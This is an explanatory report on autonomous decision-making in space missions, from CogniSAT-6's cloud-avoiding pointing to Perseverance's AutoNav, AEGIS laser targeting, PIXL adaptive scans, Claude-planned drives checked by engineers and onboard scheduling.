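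*Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the satellite chose where to look. A neural network marks the clouds in the first picture, and the software averages them along the direction of flight to get the cloud cover of each strip of ground. Suppose six neighbouring strips are 90, 80, 30, 10, 20 and 70 percent cloudy, and the camera can cover three adjacent strips. The four possible choices add up to 200, 120, 60 and 100, so the software picks the third, the strips with 30, 10 and 20 percent cloud cover. It then uses a table that people calculated beforehand to look up the angle to roll the satellite.

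The table also has to allow for the Earth's rotation. At the equator, the ground moves up to 42 kilometres sideways in 90 seconds, so a satellite that aimed at the clear patch's original position would miss it. The team discovered only in flight that the colour bands, which the camera recorded one after another, did not line up at such a steep angle, so they switched to a neural network that needed only one band.

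The satellite had made eight test flights of the software by 29 August 2025, over places including Brazil and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The tests showed that the whole process fits into 90 seconds, and Chien and colleagues call the demonstration successful. They do not report how many clouds the satellite avoided compared with a camera that always pointed straight down, so it is unclear how much the software improves the pictures. In one test the satellite finished its turn in 60 to 70 seconds, which suggests that it could look less far ahead and get a less distorted first picture.

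CogniSAT-6 had a much simpler task than CASPER because it selected one angle from a prepared list and had no schedule to rearrange. Planning becomes harder when an instrument cannot run all the time. A storm radar with limited energy might use it up on an ordinary cloud just before a rare storm comes into view. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) describes many existing methods as greedy, meaning that they take the best target available at the moment, and compares them with planners that learn when to wait. A 2026 study, *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data*, adds pictures from high-orbiting satellites, which can show the weather farther along the route than the observing satellite's own camera can.

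JPL also wants satellites to direct each other. In JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), a leading satellite finds a target and passes it to one following behind, so the leader would not need to turn back within 90 seconds. The team has planned a year-long demonstration for 2026 and 2027. In November 2026, SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reported that Ubotica, the Irish company that supplied CogniSAT-6's processor, had demonstrated scheduling on board a satellite for watching the sea.

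## Driving on Mars, 1997 to 2026

Unlike a landing spacecraft, a Mars rover can stop and wait for Earth. If its software finds no safe way ahead, it ends the drive, and the mission usually loses only the rest of that sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes). Driving on by mistake could end the mission, because nobody can lift a rover off a rock or dig it out of sand. Rovers have been able to steer themselves around obstacles since the first one landed in 1997, but until 2021 people planned nearly all the driving on NASA's rovers, mainly because the software was slow.

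### From 20 points to a map

Sojourner, which drove about 100 metres in 1997, projected laser stripes onto the ground ahead and photographed where they fell. This gave it 20 measurement points, while Perseverance gets 600,000 from each look, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Twenty points could reveal a rock or a drop just in front of the rover, but they were too few to plan a route between several rocks.

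Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, used stereo vision. A rock appears in slightly different positions in pictures from two cameras mounted side by side. The difference is larger for nearer rocks, so software can calculate the distance to thousands of points. A program called GESTALT turned these points into a map of small squares and rated each square for roughness and steps in height. It compared a set of curved paths, called arcs, and chose one that avoided badly rated squares and led towards the goal. The rover drove a short way along the arc, stopped and repeated the process.

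GESTALT treated the rover as a single point and in effect enlarged each rock by the rover's radius to keep the whole vehicle clear of it, as Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*. The rover could therefore never straddle a rock, even one low enough to pass under its body. Where rocks were close together, the enlarged rocks merged and left no way through. GESTALT frequently failed to find a path where rocks covered 10 percent of the ground.

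Another program, visual odometry, measured how far the rover had moved. Counting wheel turns is unreliable because wheels can spin in loose sand. Visual odometry picks out distinctive features in one pair of pictures, finds them again in the next pair, and calculates the movement that would explain the change. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover a metre but the rover has advanced only 60 centimetres, the slip is 40 percent. The rover stops when slip exceeds a limit set by its operators.

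### Two minutes for each step

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) compares the equipment of NASA's rovers. The distances in the last column are from NASA JPL, as of 11 October 2026.

| Rover | Landed | Processor speed | Stereo pixels per step | Pause per step | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 2 MHz | 20 | Unknown | 0.1 km |
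| Spirit | 2004 | 20 MHz | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 2 minutes | 7.7 km |
| Opportunity | 2004 | 20 MHz | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 2 minutes | 45.16 km |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 133 MHz | 40,000 to 200,000 | About 2 minutes | 38.07 km |
| Perseverance | 2021 | Two at 133 MHz, plus an image-processing chip | 240,000 to 1,200,000 | Usually none | 45.22 km |

Curiosity's computer was more than six times as fast as Opportunity's, but its software processed four times as many pixels, so the pause for processing hardly changed. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second, Curiosity needs 24 seconds to drive a metre. If it stopped for two minutes after every metre, its average speed would fall from about 150 metres per hour to 25. Mars Daily's *Perseverance Mars rover to use AutoNav in new self driving mode* reports that it covered about 20 metres per hour in practice.

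Operators therefore used this self-driving software, known as rover AutoNav, mainly to extend drives a little. They planned the first part themselves, over ground they could see in the latest pictures, and let the rover continue alone for some tens of metres. Rover AutoNav accounted for less than 7 percent of the driving on the Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity missions. Curiosity's team had further reasons to avoid it, including wheel damage and the priority given to sampling. By April 2022 the rover had driven only 1,117 metres autonomously.

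China's Zhurong rover, which landed in 2021, also extended planned drives autonomously. Rankin and colleagues cite a Chinese report that it drove more than 40 percent of roughly its first kilometre autonomously, but never covered more than about 15 metres that way in one sol.

### How Perseverance chooses a path

Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, which includes a chip with circuits configured for stereo vision and visual odometry. The rover can analyse the ground while driving, and its wheel motors, rather than its computer, now limit its speed.

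The newest version of rover AutoNav uses a path planner called ENav, which looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. Each planning cycle goes like this:

1. The rover takes a pair of pictures, about one pair for every metre it drives.
2. The software builds a height map, a grid that records the height of the ground in each square.
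3. ENav generates hundreds of candidate paths, estimates what it would cost to reach the goal by each one, and sorts them from cheapest to most expensive.
4. Starting at the top of the list, it checks dozens of positions along each path for danger.
5. The rover follows a path that passes the check. If none passes, it stops.

The safety check takes the vast majority of ENav's computing time, so ENav sorts the paths first. According to *MLNav* (2022), it normally stops before the end of the list because it accepts the first safe path instead of searching for the best one. In the worst case, only the last path is safe and ENav has to check them all.

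Crowded ground makes this more likely, because many of the most direct paths fail. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) proposes a program that learns from past checks to predict which paths will pass, and sorts the list by those predictions. The original check would still have to approve every path, so a bad prediction could waste time or lead to a longer route, but it could not send the rover down a rejected path.

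### A bound on tilt

The safety check is called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE. Perseverance's six wheels are attached to pivoting arms, so the angle of its body depends on the height of every wheel. Calculating exactly how the rover would settle on uneven ground takes too long on its computer, so ACE calculates the worst case instead.

For each position along a path, ACE draws a box around the area where each wheel might touch the ground and finds the lowest and highest ground inside it. From these heights and the geometry of the suspension, it calculates the possible ranges of the rover's tilt, suspension angles and clearance under its body. If the worst value in any range breaks a safety limit, ACE rejects the position.

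Sideways tilt is the simplest case. It depends on the heights of two joints, one on each side, where the suspension meets the body:

sin(tilt) = (height of right joint − height of left joint) / distance between joints

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the joints are 1.2 metres apart and a rock lies in the box for one of the right wheels. From the wheel heights, ACE calculates that the left joint could be 0 to 5 cm above its level on flat ground, and the right joint 0 to 20 cm. The tilt to the left is greatest when the right joint is at 20 cm and the left at 0. Its sine is then 0.20 / 1.2, so the tilt is 9.6 degrees. The greatest tilt to the right, with the left joint at 5 cm and the right at 0, is 2.4 degrees.

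Both are within a limit of 16 degrees, so the position passes this part of the check. A taller rock that could raise the right joint by 35 cm would give a bound of 17 degrees, so ACE would reject the position even if the wheel was going to pass beside it.

Otsu and colleagues describe such a false alarm in a simulated drive, where the bound on forward tilt reached about 10 degrees when the real tilt was about 1 degree. Even so, ACE is much less restrictive than GESTALT because it considers where the wheels will go. It lets the rover drive over a rock that fits between its wheels and under its body. This was important at Jezero Crater, where orbital images suggested that rocks covered up to 15 or 20 percent of the ground in places.

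The bounds that Otsu and colleagues call guaranteed are guaranteed only if the height map is accurate. In simulation, with perfect maps, the rover always stayed within them. When a real test rover drove 130 metres, about 1.3 percent of the measurements fell outside the bounds because of small errors in the ground heights measured by its cameras. Adding a 15-millimetre margin to the heights would have put every measurement within the bounds, but the team calculated this from the same drives, so it is weaker evidence than a new test. They also tested the software for 42 days on a larger rover at JPL. By the end, it could drive about 40 metres through terrain with rocks covering up to 15 percent of the ground.

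### What people still decide

ENav steers the rover around rocks, but people choose its destination. They use orbital images to plan a route and mark waypoints along it, about 120 metres apart in the 2022 campaign that Rankin and colleagues describe. If they have recent images from the rover, they usually plan up to the first 30 metres of the drive in detail.

Human operators also draw keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter. Rover AutoNav analyses only the shape of the ground, and loose sand can look as smooth as firm soil on a height map. In 2009, Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. Operators therefore have to mark suspected sand traps, as well as places the rover might damage by driving over them, such as scientific targets.

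The team sets the limits on tilt and slip, and decides how long the rover may drive. The motors have to be warm, the Sun must not shine into the cameras, and the rover generally has to stand still to communicate. During the 2022 campaign these restrictions never left more than four and a quarter hours for driving in a sol. (Since 2023 an onboard scheduler has also fitted drives in among the rover's other activities.)

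### Five kilometres in 31 sols

In March 2022 Perseverance had to reach an ancient river delta. The direct route, about 2.4 km long, crossed sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where the team expected the rover to cover less than 50 metres on many sols. They chose a 4.8 km route around them because rover AutoNav could manage 200 to 250 metres a sol there. They predicted 22 drives, and it took 24. Over 31 sols the rover drove 5,063 metres, 94.8 percent of it with rover AutoNav. Both the software's speed and the team's choice of ground that suited it made this possible.

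The campaign included the longest drive without human review, 699.9 metres over three sols. Operators sent new instructions each sol, but they planned the second and third drives before receiving the results of the previous one. For each of these drives, they repeated the existing list of waypoints and added more at the end. The rover had stored the number of the section it had reached, so it could continue from there.

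A year later, Perseverance crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in six sols of autonomous driving. Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on the software, estimated in Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more sols. Including the sols Perseverance spent on science, which the estimate leaves out, the crossing took just over a month, so faster driving shortened the whole visit by less than a factor of three.

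Perseverance holds the record for the longest drive in a single sol, 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) gives the duration as about 4 hours and 24 minutes, which works out to about 94 metres per hour. Before Perseverance, the record was Opportunity's 219 metres. Perseverance passed Opportunity's total distance of 45.16 km on 11 October 2026, after 2,006 sols. Opportunity's mission lasted 5,111 sols.

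### What "90 percent autonomous" includes

NASA JPL reports that Perseverance has driven more than 90 percent of its distance using AutoNav "to evaluate the terrain", compared with about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity. These percentages describe the distance over which AutoNav evaluated the terrain, which is not necessarily the distance over which it chose the path.

*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rover mapped the ground and steered around hazards for about 75 percent of the distance it had driven by September 2024. For another 15 percent, it made a map but followed a path sent from Earth regardless of what the map showed. For 0.6 percent, it followed a path from Earth but would have stopped for a hazard. These three modes account for about 90 percent of the distance, and the rover drove the rest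 without making a map.

The rover could therefore choose its own path in about three-quarters of its driving. Even so, Perseverance had driven 31.9 km in this mode by December 2025, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues in *Roving on the Edge*. Opportunity drove 2.4 km autonomously in 14 years, as Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*. Perseverance was also faster in this mode, averaging 93 metres per hour compared with 82 when it followed a path from Earth without acting on a map.

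### Slopes, sand and bare ground

Most drives end because time runs out, and operators consider many of the other stops normal too. If the rover stops because a previously unknown obstacle keeps it from finding a safe path, the software has worked as intended.

From 20 March to 24 May 2024, AutoNav could not drive Perseverance at all, so people guided the rover by hand. It had entered an area with more rocks and with slopes above 16 degrees, the steepest its software would accept. Engineers had based that limit on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand dunes. Perseverance had already been on a 25-degree slope in early 2023, so the limit was well below what it could manage on better ground.

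A team formed in April 2024 to adapt the software. The team changed command sequences and raised some limits, including the tilt limit, after running many simulated drives with random variations. It also made 14 changes to the flight software, 12 of them to ENav. That autumn Perseverance began climbing the rim of Jezero Crater, and it became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes above 20 degrees with autonomous navigation.

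The hardest part was a hill that the team had expected to be easy. It sloped at only 15 to 20 degrees and looked like ground that Curiosity and Perseverance had crossed, but the soil was looser than expected. The rover slipped so much that many drives ended early, even after operators raised the slip limits. They tried driving it backwards and across the slope, and eventually reached firmer ground where rocks showed through the soil. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock at another site, Midtoya, where slip exceeded 94 percent and a metre of wheel motion moved the rover less than 6 centimetres.

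Near the top, the ground had too few visible features for visual odometry. The program had succeeded 99.83 percent of the time over the whole mission, but 34 of its failures, or 42 percent of the total, came on one 75-metre stretch. Two drives stopped there, because stopping was the software's only response to failed measurements. For the third, on 3 December 2024, operators switched off the standard protection and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. They did so because they knew the ground was firm and the rover was designed to free itself even if its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. After 26 metres the rover reached ground with more visible features, and the program worked again.

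Rover AutoNav also can't detect what is below the surface. In August 2023, steering motors on Perseverance stalled when its wheels pushed against mostly buried rocks, which the team called icebergs. The team reduced the number of turns on the spot, and later software lets the rover steer less.

Perseverance began using the 14 changes to its flight software in August 2025, more than a year after the two months of manual driving. Testing caused part of the delay, because the full-size test rover could not drive after engineers removed its wheel motors to find out how long such motors last. The project installed the software anyway but did not turn on the new driving features that it had not fully tested. Maimone and colleagues report that some tests were still unfinished, partly because the team had lost many members.

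### Finding its place on the map

Visual odometry measures each short movement accurately, but small errors add up. On a long drive, Perseverance's estimate of its position can be wrong by up to 35 metres, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The rover can still avoid rocks it can see, but it can misjudge where it is relative to keep-out zones, which people draw on an orbital map.

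The software keeps the rover farther from the keep-out zones as uncertainty about its position grows. If two zones are 60 metres apart and the rover could be 35 metres from its estimated position, no path between them is certain to avoid both. Perseverance faced a similar problem during the 2022 campaign, when it had to pass between two craters. After driving 470 metres without a correction from Earth, it found no path that was sure to stay out of the zones and stopped, as its operators had expected.

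When a rover's position was uncertain, it usually sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists compared it with orbital pictures and sent back the position. That could take a day or more. A program called Mars Global Localization now makes the comparison on board. The rover takes five pairs of pictures and combines them into a view from above, which the program matches to a stored orbital map. This takes about two minutes and gives the position to within about 25 centimetres. In tests with data from 264 earlier stops, the program found the right place every time.

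The program needs a faster computer than the two that drive the rover. It runs on a commercial phone processor that Perseverance carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor's memory isn't hardened against radiation, and engineers found dozens of faulty bits. They blocked off the affected memory and had the rover repeat each calculation until two results were within about 10 centimetres of each other.

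The rover first used the program in regular operations on 2 February 2026, after driving 159 metres autonomously. The first attempt failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical results, so the rover accepted the position. The rover used the program again on 16 February, with no memory errors.

Repeating the calculation protects against faulty memory, but if two places looked alike from above, the program could choose the wrong one both times. The 264 successful tests suggest that this is rare. NASA JPL says the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, but it still needs a map of the area and a route from Earth. The map for the February drives covered about one square kilometre.

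### Waypoints written by Claude

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. The planning took place on Earth, where Claude marked the waypoints that people normally mark.

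According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers gave Claude data and instructions based on their years of driving the rover. Claude used orbital pictures and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields, outcrops and sand ripples. It then built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL had developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

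The engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use for ordinary drives, which predicts the rover's positions and checks more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed more clearly the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

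This correction conflicts with parts of NASA JPL's account, which describes a route created "without the input of human route planners" and says that Claude used the same imagery as human planners. Anthropic says people had a better view of the corridor than Claude did and used it to change the plan. The change was small, but it concerned sand, which rover AutoNav is poorly equipped to assess.

The drives are an example of automated planning on the ground. Claude finished its work before the commands left Earth, so it could not respond to anything the rover met on the way. Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav mapped the terrain and chose the path, as it would have if people had written the same waypoints. Earth Observing-1 divided the work similarly between a planner on the ground, which took over people's tasks, and another on the satellite, which could change the plan later.

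Engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time needed to plan a route, which would help a team that has lost staff. Two successful drives show that the method can work, but neither account compares Claude's routes with routes people drew for the same ground, or reports how long the checking took. JPL hopes eventually to run such systems on rovers and helicopters themselves, but Perseverance's main computers, at 133 megahertz, are far too slow for a model like Claude.

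## Choosing science targets on Mars, 2007 to 2026

A rover usually ends a drive somewhere that scientists have seen only from orbit or from a distance. Mission teams normally send commands once per sol, in the Martian morning. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*, explain that people cannot choose targets at the new location until pictures of it reach Earth. Their commands go up with the next plan, on the following sol at the earliest, although the rover may have hours of daylight and power left after the drive.

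The rover can use that time for panoramas and pictures of the sky, but not for instruments that need precise aim. ChemCam, on the Curiosity rover, fires a laser at rocks up to 7 metres away and identifies chemical elements from the light the vaporised material gives off. It measures a spot less than a millimetre across, so people or software have to choose that spot.

### Dust devils and clouds

The first software to analyse science data on board a Mars rover had the easier job of deciding which pictures were worth sending. In March 2005 Spirit began to photograph dust devils, which are small, dusty whirlwinds, in occasional pictures. According to The Planetary Society's *Gusev dust devil, sol 459*, the team relied on luck at first, then had the rover take pictures in series of 21. Spirit sent a few in full and thumbnails of them all, and people used the thumbnails to decide which others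 to request.

By 2007 Spirit and Opportunity had programs that could sort pictures on board. One compared successive pictures of the same scene to find moving dust devils, and another looked for clouds by measuring variations in the sky's brightness. In an example from JPL's *Onboard Science* (2007), the cloud detector summarised a 2-megabyte picture in a 512-byte thumbnail, about 4,000 times smaller. These programs could analyse only pictures that people had commanded the rovers to take, and they could not aim a camera at anything new.

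### How AEGIS picks a rock

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is software that can aim an instrument. JPL uploaded it to Opportunity in December 2009 to choose rocks for close-ups with the rover's colour camera. *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, by Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, describes how it works.

The rover first takes a wide picture with its navigation camera. A part of AEGIS called Rockster detects sharp changes in brightness, which often mark the edge of a rock. Many of these edges have gaps, for example where soil covers part of an outcrop. Rockster splits the edges into smooth pieces, joins pieces whose ends are close together, and keeps the outlines that enclose an area.

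AEGIS then measures the brightness, size and shape of each outlined area. Brightness is the average grey level of the area's pixels. Size can be the number of pixels or the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the outline. For shape, AEGIS fits an ellipse to the outline and calculates the outline's ruggedness, which is the square of its perimeter divided by its area. Opportunity's version had no distance measurements, so a small rock nearby could count as larger than a distant boulder.

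Scientists choose one or two of these measurements, and AEGIS scores each rock:

score = *a*₁*x*₁ + *b* × *a*₂*x*₂

The measurements are *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each *a* is +1 if the scientists want a high value and −1 if they want a low one, and *b*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second measurement counts. Suppose they want large, dark rocks and set *b* to 0.5. With made-up values between 0 and 1, a rock of size 0.9 and brightness 0.8 scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A smaller, darker rock of size 0.7 and brightness 0.2 scores 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so AEGIS ranks it higher. Scientists can also set limits to exclude some rocks, such as very small ones.

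An earlier version of AEGIS included a planner that could wait until a good target was found before making room for an extra observation. It required too much computation for Opportunity, so operators reserved the time, power and memory beforehand, even though the rover might find nothing to photograph.

In ten of the first 16 runs on Opportunity, nearly all the targets AEGIS listed were rocks. One run reached its time limit. The pictures from the other five showed mainly soil. AEGIS correctly found nothing in two of them, but in the other three its top choice was compressed soil in the rover's tracks, rover cables or something near the horizon instead of a rock. Such a mistake wasted a photograph on Opportunity, but could do more harm with a laser.

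### Aiming Curiosity's laser

JPL installed AEGIS on Curiosity in October 2015. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) reports that the team gave it more authority in stages over several months, first letting it process images and eventually point ChemCam and fire its laser. Scientists began using it routinely in May 2016. Curiosity's navigation cameras measure distance, so AEGIS could now exclude rocks beyond the laser's range.

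On 14 July 2016, for example, Curiosity drove 13 metres. Scientists had asked for bright outcrop because the darker rocks there tended to be loose. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* describes how AEGIS found such a rock and ChemCam fired its laser at a grid of nine points on it, within half an hour of the navigation picture.

AEGIS can also correct ChemCam's aim at a target that people have chosen. The mast that carries ChemCam typically points with an uncertainty of about 2 milliradians, according to JPL. At 3 metres that is 6 millimetres, and the mineral veins that interest scientists are often less than 5 millimetres wide. AEGIS takes a picture through ChemCam's telescope, finds the vein and adjusts the aim, which takes about 95 seconds. Francis and Estlin report that, as of March 2018, it had improved the aim every time.

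### Compared with firing blind

Before AEGIS, Curiosity sometimes fired ChemCam at a preset angle after a drive, regardless of what was there. The laser hit soil half the time, according to JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*. AEGIS should be judged against this blind targeting, because people could not have chosen targets in the time available.

In *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*, Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017) assessed AEGIS over 2.5 km of driving into new terrain. It selected the material that scientists most wanted more than 93 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent expected without intelligent targeting. *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* reports 54 uses in roughly the first year. If the 93 percent rate applies to all of them, AEGIS succeeded at least 51 times, compared with about 13 expected without intelligent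 targeting. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference, although the 24 percent rate is an estimate rather than an observed result.

AEGIS kept its advantage over blind targeting. JPL reports that from 2016 to 2020 it chose the preferred material more than 86 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for blind targeting. If any rock counts as a success, the figures are more than 90 percent and less than 40 percent. AEGIS therefore made hitting the preferred material more than four times as likely, but hitting any rock only a little more than twice as likely.

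ChemCam's average rate rose from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol after AEGIS came into use, though other changes in the mission may have contributed. JPL calls this a 25 percent increase, but the two figures give 22 percent. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance.

### On Perseverance

Tests of AEGIS with SuperCam, Perseverance's laser instrument, began in March 2022 with pictures only, according to Mars Daily's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap*. The team started using AEGIS with standard settings in May 2022 and could adjust them from February 2023.

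AEGIS is most useful when the rover has to cover ground quickly. During 83 sols in 2024, when driving took up much of Perseverance's time, AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 targets that SuperCam measured with its laser, and people chose the rest, according to Francis and colleagues (2024). In 12 of the 48 plans sent to the rover, AEGIS chose every target. Once, measurements of targets chosen by AEGIS showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the rover moved on without taking a sample.

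AEGIS's usual settings favour pale outcrop. Where rocks are few, small and dark, it sometimes selects the pale soil between them. Once it selected nothing because AutoNav had stopped the rover on a slope with the navigation camera facing the Sun. The team aimed the camera away from the west for the rest of that drive campaign.

SuperCam's laser can pit titanium, and it typically fires 300 times at each AEGIS target. Pointing the instrument too close to the Sun can also damage it. Operators define the zones where it may point. Within them, AEGIS rejects targets too near the Sun and uses the actual positions of the arm and suspension to reject any that would put the rover in the beam. The rover's flight software then applies the same checks to every command, whether from AEGIS or from people. If the rover or its arm moves after AEGIS selects a target, the rover cancels the observation. No AEGIS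 command on Perseverance has yet failed the second set of checks.

People also set the ranking criteria, the direction of the first picture and the details of the laser measurement, and they interpret the results. AEGIS selects rocks only by their appearance and position.

### PIXL's longer looks

PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, responds to composition. It scans a patch of rock point by point, usually overnight. A common scan measures 2,337 points in a 5 by 7 millimetre area for 10 seconds each and takes about 10 hours. Longer measurements would be more precise, but there isn't time to make them at every point, and nobody knows beforehand where the rare minerals are.

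*Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the instrument decides which points to measure for longer. After measuring each point for 10 seconds, the software reduces the X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, most of which represent the signal from one element. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, PIXL measures the point for another 30 seconds. Increasing the time from 10 to 40 seconds doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, which grows with the square root of the time.

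In the rule for phosphate minerals, for example, the weight is about 0.96 for phosphorus, −0.10 for silicon and −0.16 for magnesium. Ignoring the other 19 weights, made-up readings of 3, 10 and 8 give 2.88 − 1.00 − 1.28 = 0.60, so PIXL would stay longer. With less phosphorus and more silicon, readings of 1, 12 and 8 give −1.52, and it would move on. The team calculated the weights from earlier scans on Mars, then assessed the rules on more than 13,300 points from later ones:

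| Rule | Points above the threshold | Of these, measured for longer | Points below the threshold measured for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 128 | 126 | 19 |
| Phosphorus | 58 | 54 | 22 |
| Titanium | 29 | 25 | 31 |
| Manganese | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Carbonates | 556 | 68 | 85 |

Lawson and colleagues report false positive rates below 0.7 percent for every rule, but the rates are this low because nearly all the points were ordinary rock. Long measurements are scarce, and more than half of those triggered by the carbonate and titanium rules were taken at points below the threshold. Carbonates are especially hard to recognise because PIXL cannot detect the X-rays from carbon, so the rule has to rely on other elements.

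Most scans allow 45 long measurements, which PIXL takes as points trigger its rules during the scan. Ten of the 12 scans in the assessment used up their allowance. On sol 865, PIXL had used its allowance by point 1,254, before it reached three zirconium-rich points that would have triggered another rule. Greedy methods for choosing satellite images have the same weakness.

The scientific gain was modest. Extra time on rare minerals corrected some measurements of their main elements and removed false detections of other elements, such as zinc, but it did not reveal any of the trace elements scientists were hoping for. It did not change the results for carbonates, which were so plentiful that PIXL already had enough data. The extra time also took little away from the scan's coverage, since spending the same 22.5 minutes on ordinary points would have enlarged the scan by only about 6 percent.

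### Finding what nobody asked for

Scientists set AEGIS to look for bright outcrop, and PIXL's rules describe minerals that scientists already considered important. Software that chooses targets this way could fail to measure something entirely new.

AEGIS chooses where to point without knowing the chemistry of the rocks, so its targets can still surprise scientists. On sol 1612, an AEGIS target had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had measured until then. Fifty sols later, another was unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron. Scientists followed up both finds. On Perseverance, an AEGIS target on sol 910 gave the first detection at Jezero Crater of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system, which scientists reported in 2025.

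A rover whose settings favour bright outcrop can miss a dark meteorite. Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues therefore tested programs that rank rocks by how much they differ from those the rover has already seen, in *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (2020). One method, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the collection of rocks at a random value of a random measurement, such as size or brightness. An unusual rock ends up alone after only a few splits.

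The team tested the programs on pictures from 28 sols of Curiosity's mission in which Francis, who works on AEGIS, had marked targets that scientists might have found new or interesting. Each program picked two targets per sol, and the highest possible score was 54. Isolation Forest scored 34, AEGIS 23 and random choice 14.5. But 34 was the best score among 12 combinations of method and measurements, and the worst was 21. A test on new pictures would show whether the best combination is really better than AEGIS.

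Some of the targets the programs chose were unusual for uninteresting reasons, such as Rockster having drawn one outline around several rocks. Wagstaff and colleagues suggested measuring one novel target and one ordinary AEGIS target after each drive. They had not yet tested whether the ranking would fit in the 16 megabytes of memory that AEGIS has on Curiosity.

Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images*, tested the programs on a grey navigation picture that showed two large meteorites. None of the programs selected either one, at least partly because Rockster had not outlined them. In a colour picture of the same scene, every selection was on a meteorite. Better ranking cannot recover a rock that was not outlined first, so a colour camera might help more than another ranking method, though this is a single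 example.

*Cloud Filtering and Novelty Detection using Onboard Machine Learning* (Wagstaff, Altinok and colleagues, 2017) reports a five-month evaluation of a novelty detector and two cloud detectors aboard the Earth Observing-1 satellite. For Mars, *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (2021) uses novelty detection on Earth to help Curiosity's planners sort new pictures. *VAD4Space* (2026) tests newer programs, trained only on typical geology, on 477 Curiosity pictures in which people had marked 237 unusual features. Like the test with Francis's list, this measures how well a program's choices match people's judgments of what is unusual, so it cannot show whether the program would detect something that people would overlook.

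## Scheduling on Perseverance, 2016 to 2026

Rover AutoNav, AEGIS and PIXL's adaptive scans make decisions within activities that are already scheduled. People scheduled activities for NASA's Mars rovers in advance until 5 October 2023, when a scheduler called the On Board Planner began scheduling them aboard Perseverance. People still choose the activities, and the scheduler arranges them during the sol and wakes, heats and shuts down the rover as they require.

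### Planning aids that stayed on Earth

The teams operating Spirit and Opportunity built their plans with MAPGEN, a program on Earth whose reasoning engine descended from Remote Agent's planner. When an operator dragged an observation to a later time, MAPGEN moved other activities as far as the constraints required. But the teams sent the finished plan to the rover as a command sequence, which no longer had this flexibility when the sol began.

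Engineers had already proposed an onboard scheduler in 2007 (Hazelrig, 2025, *Simple Planner*). It would have used CASPER, which was then planning Earth Observing-1's work every day, but the proposal was not approved.

Curiosity therefore worked from a master sequence, as Perseverance did for its first two and a half years. The master sequence woke the rover, started each activity and shut the rover down at fixed times. Operators could not specify in it that one activity depended on another. As with other fixed sequences, they allowed enough time for a slow drive, and any time left over from a quick one went unused.

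*In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a 2016 JPL study of Curiosity's campaigns, which found that activities came in 28 percent below their predictions on average. Applied to time, this means an activity given an hour needed about 43 minutes. Perfect predictions would have made room for at most 39 percent more activities. The real gain would have been smaller, because daylight, data transmission and the team's working hours also limit what the rover can do in a sol.

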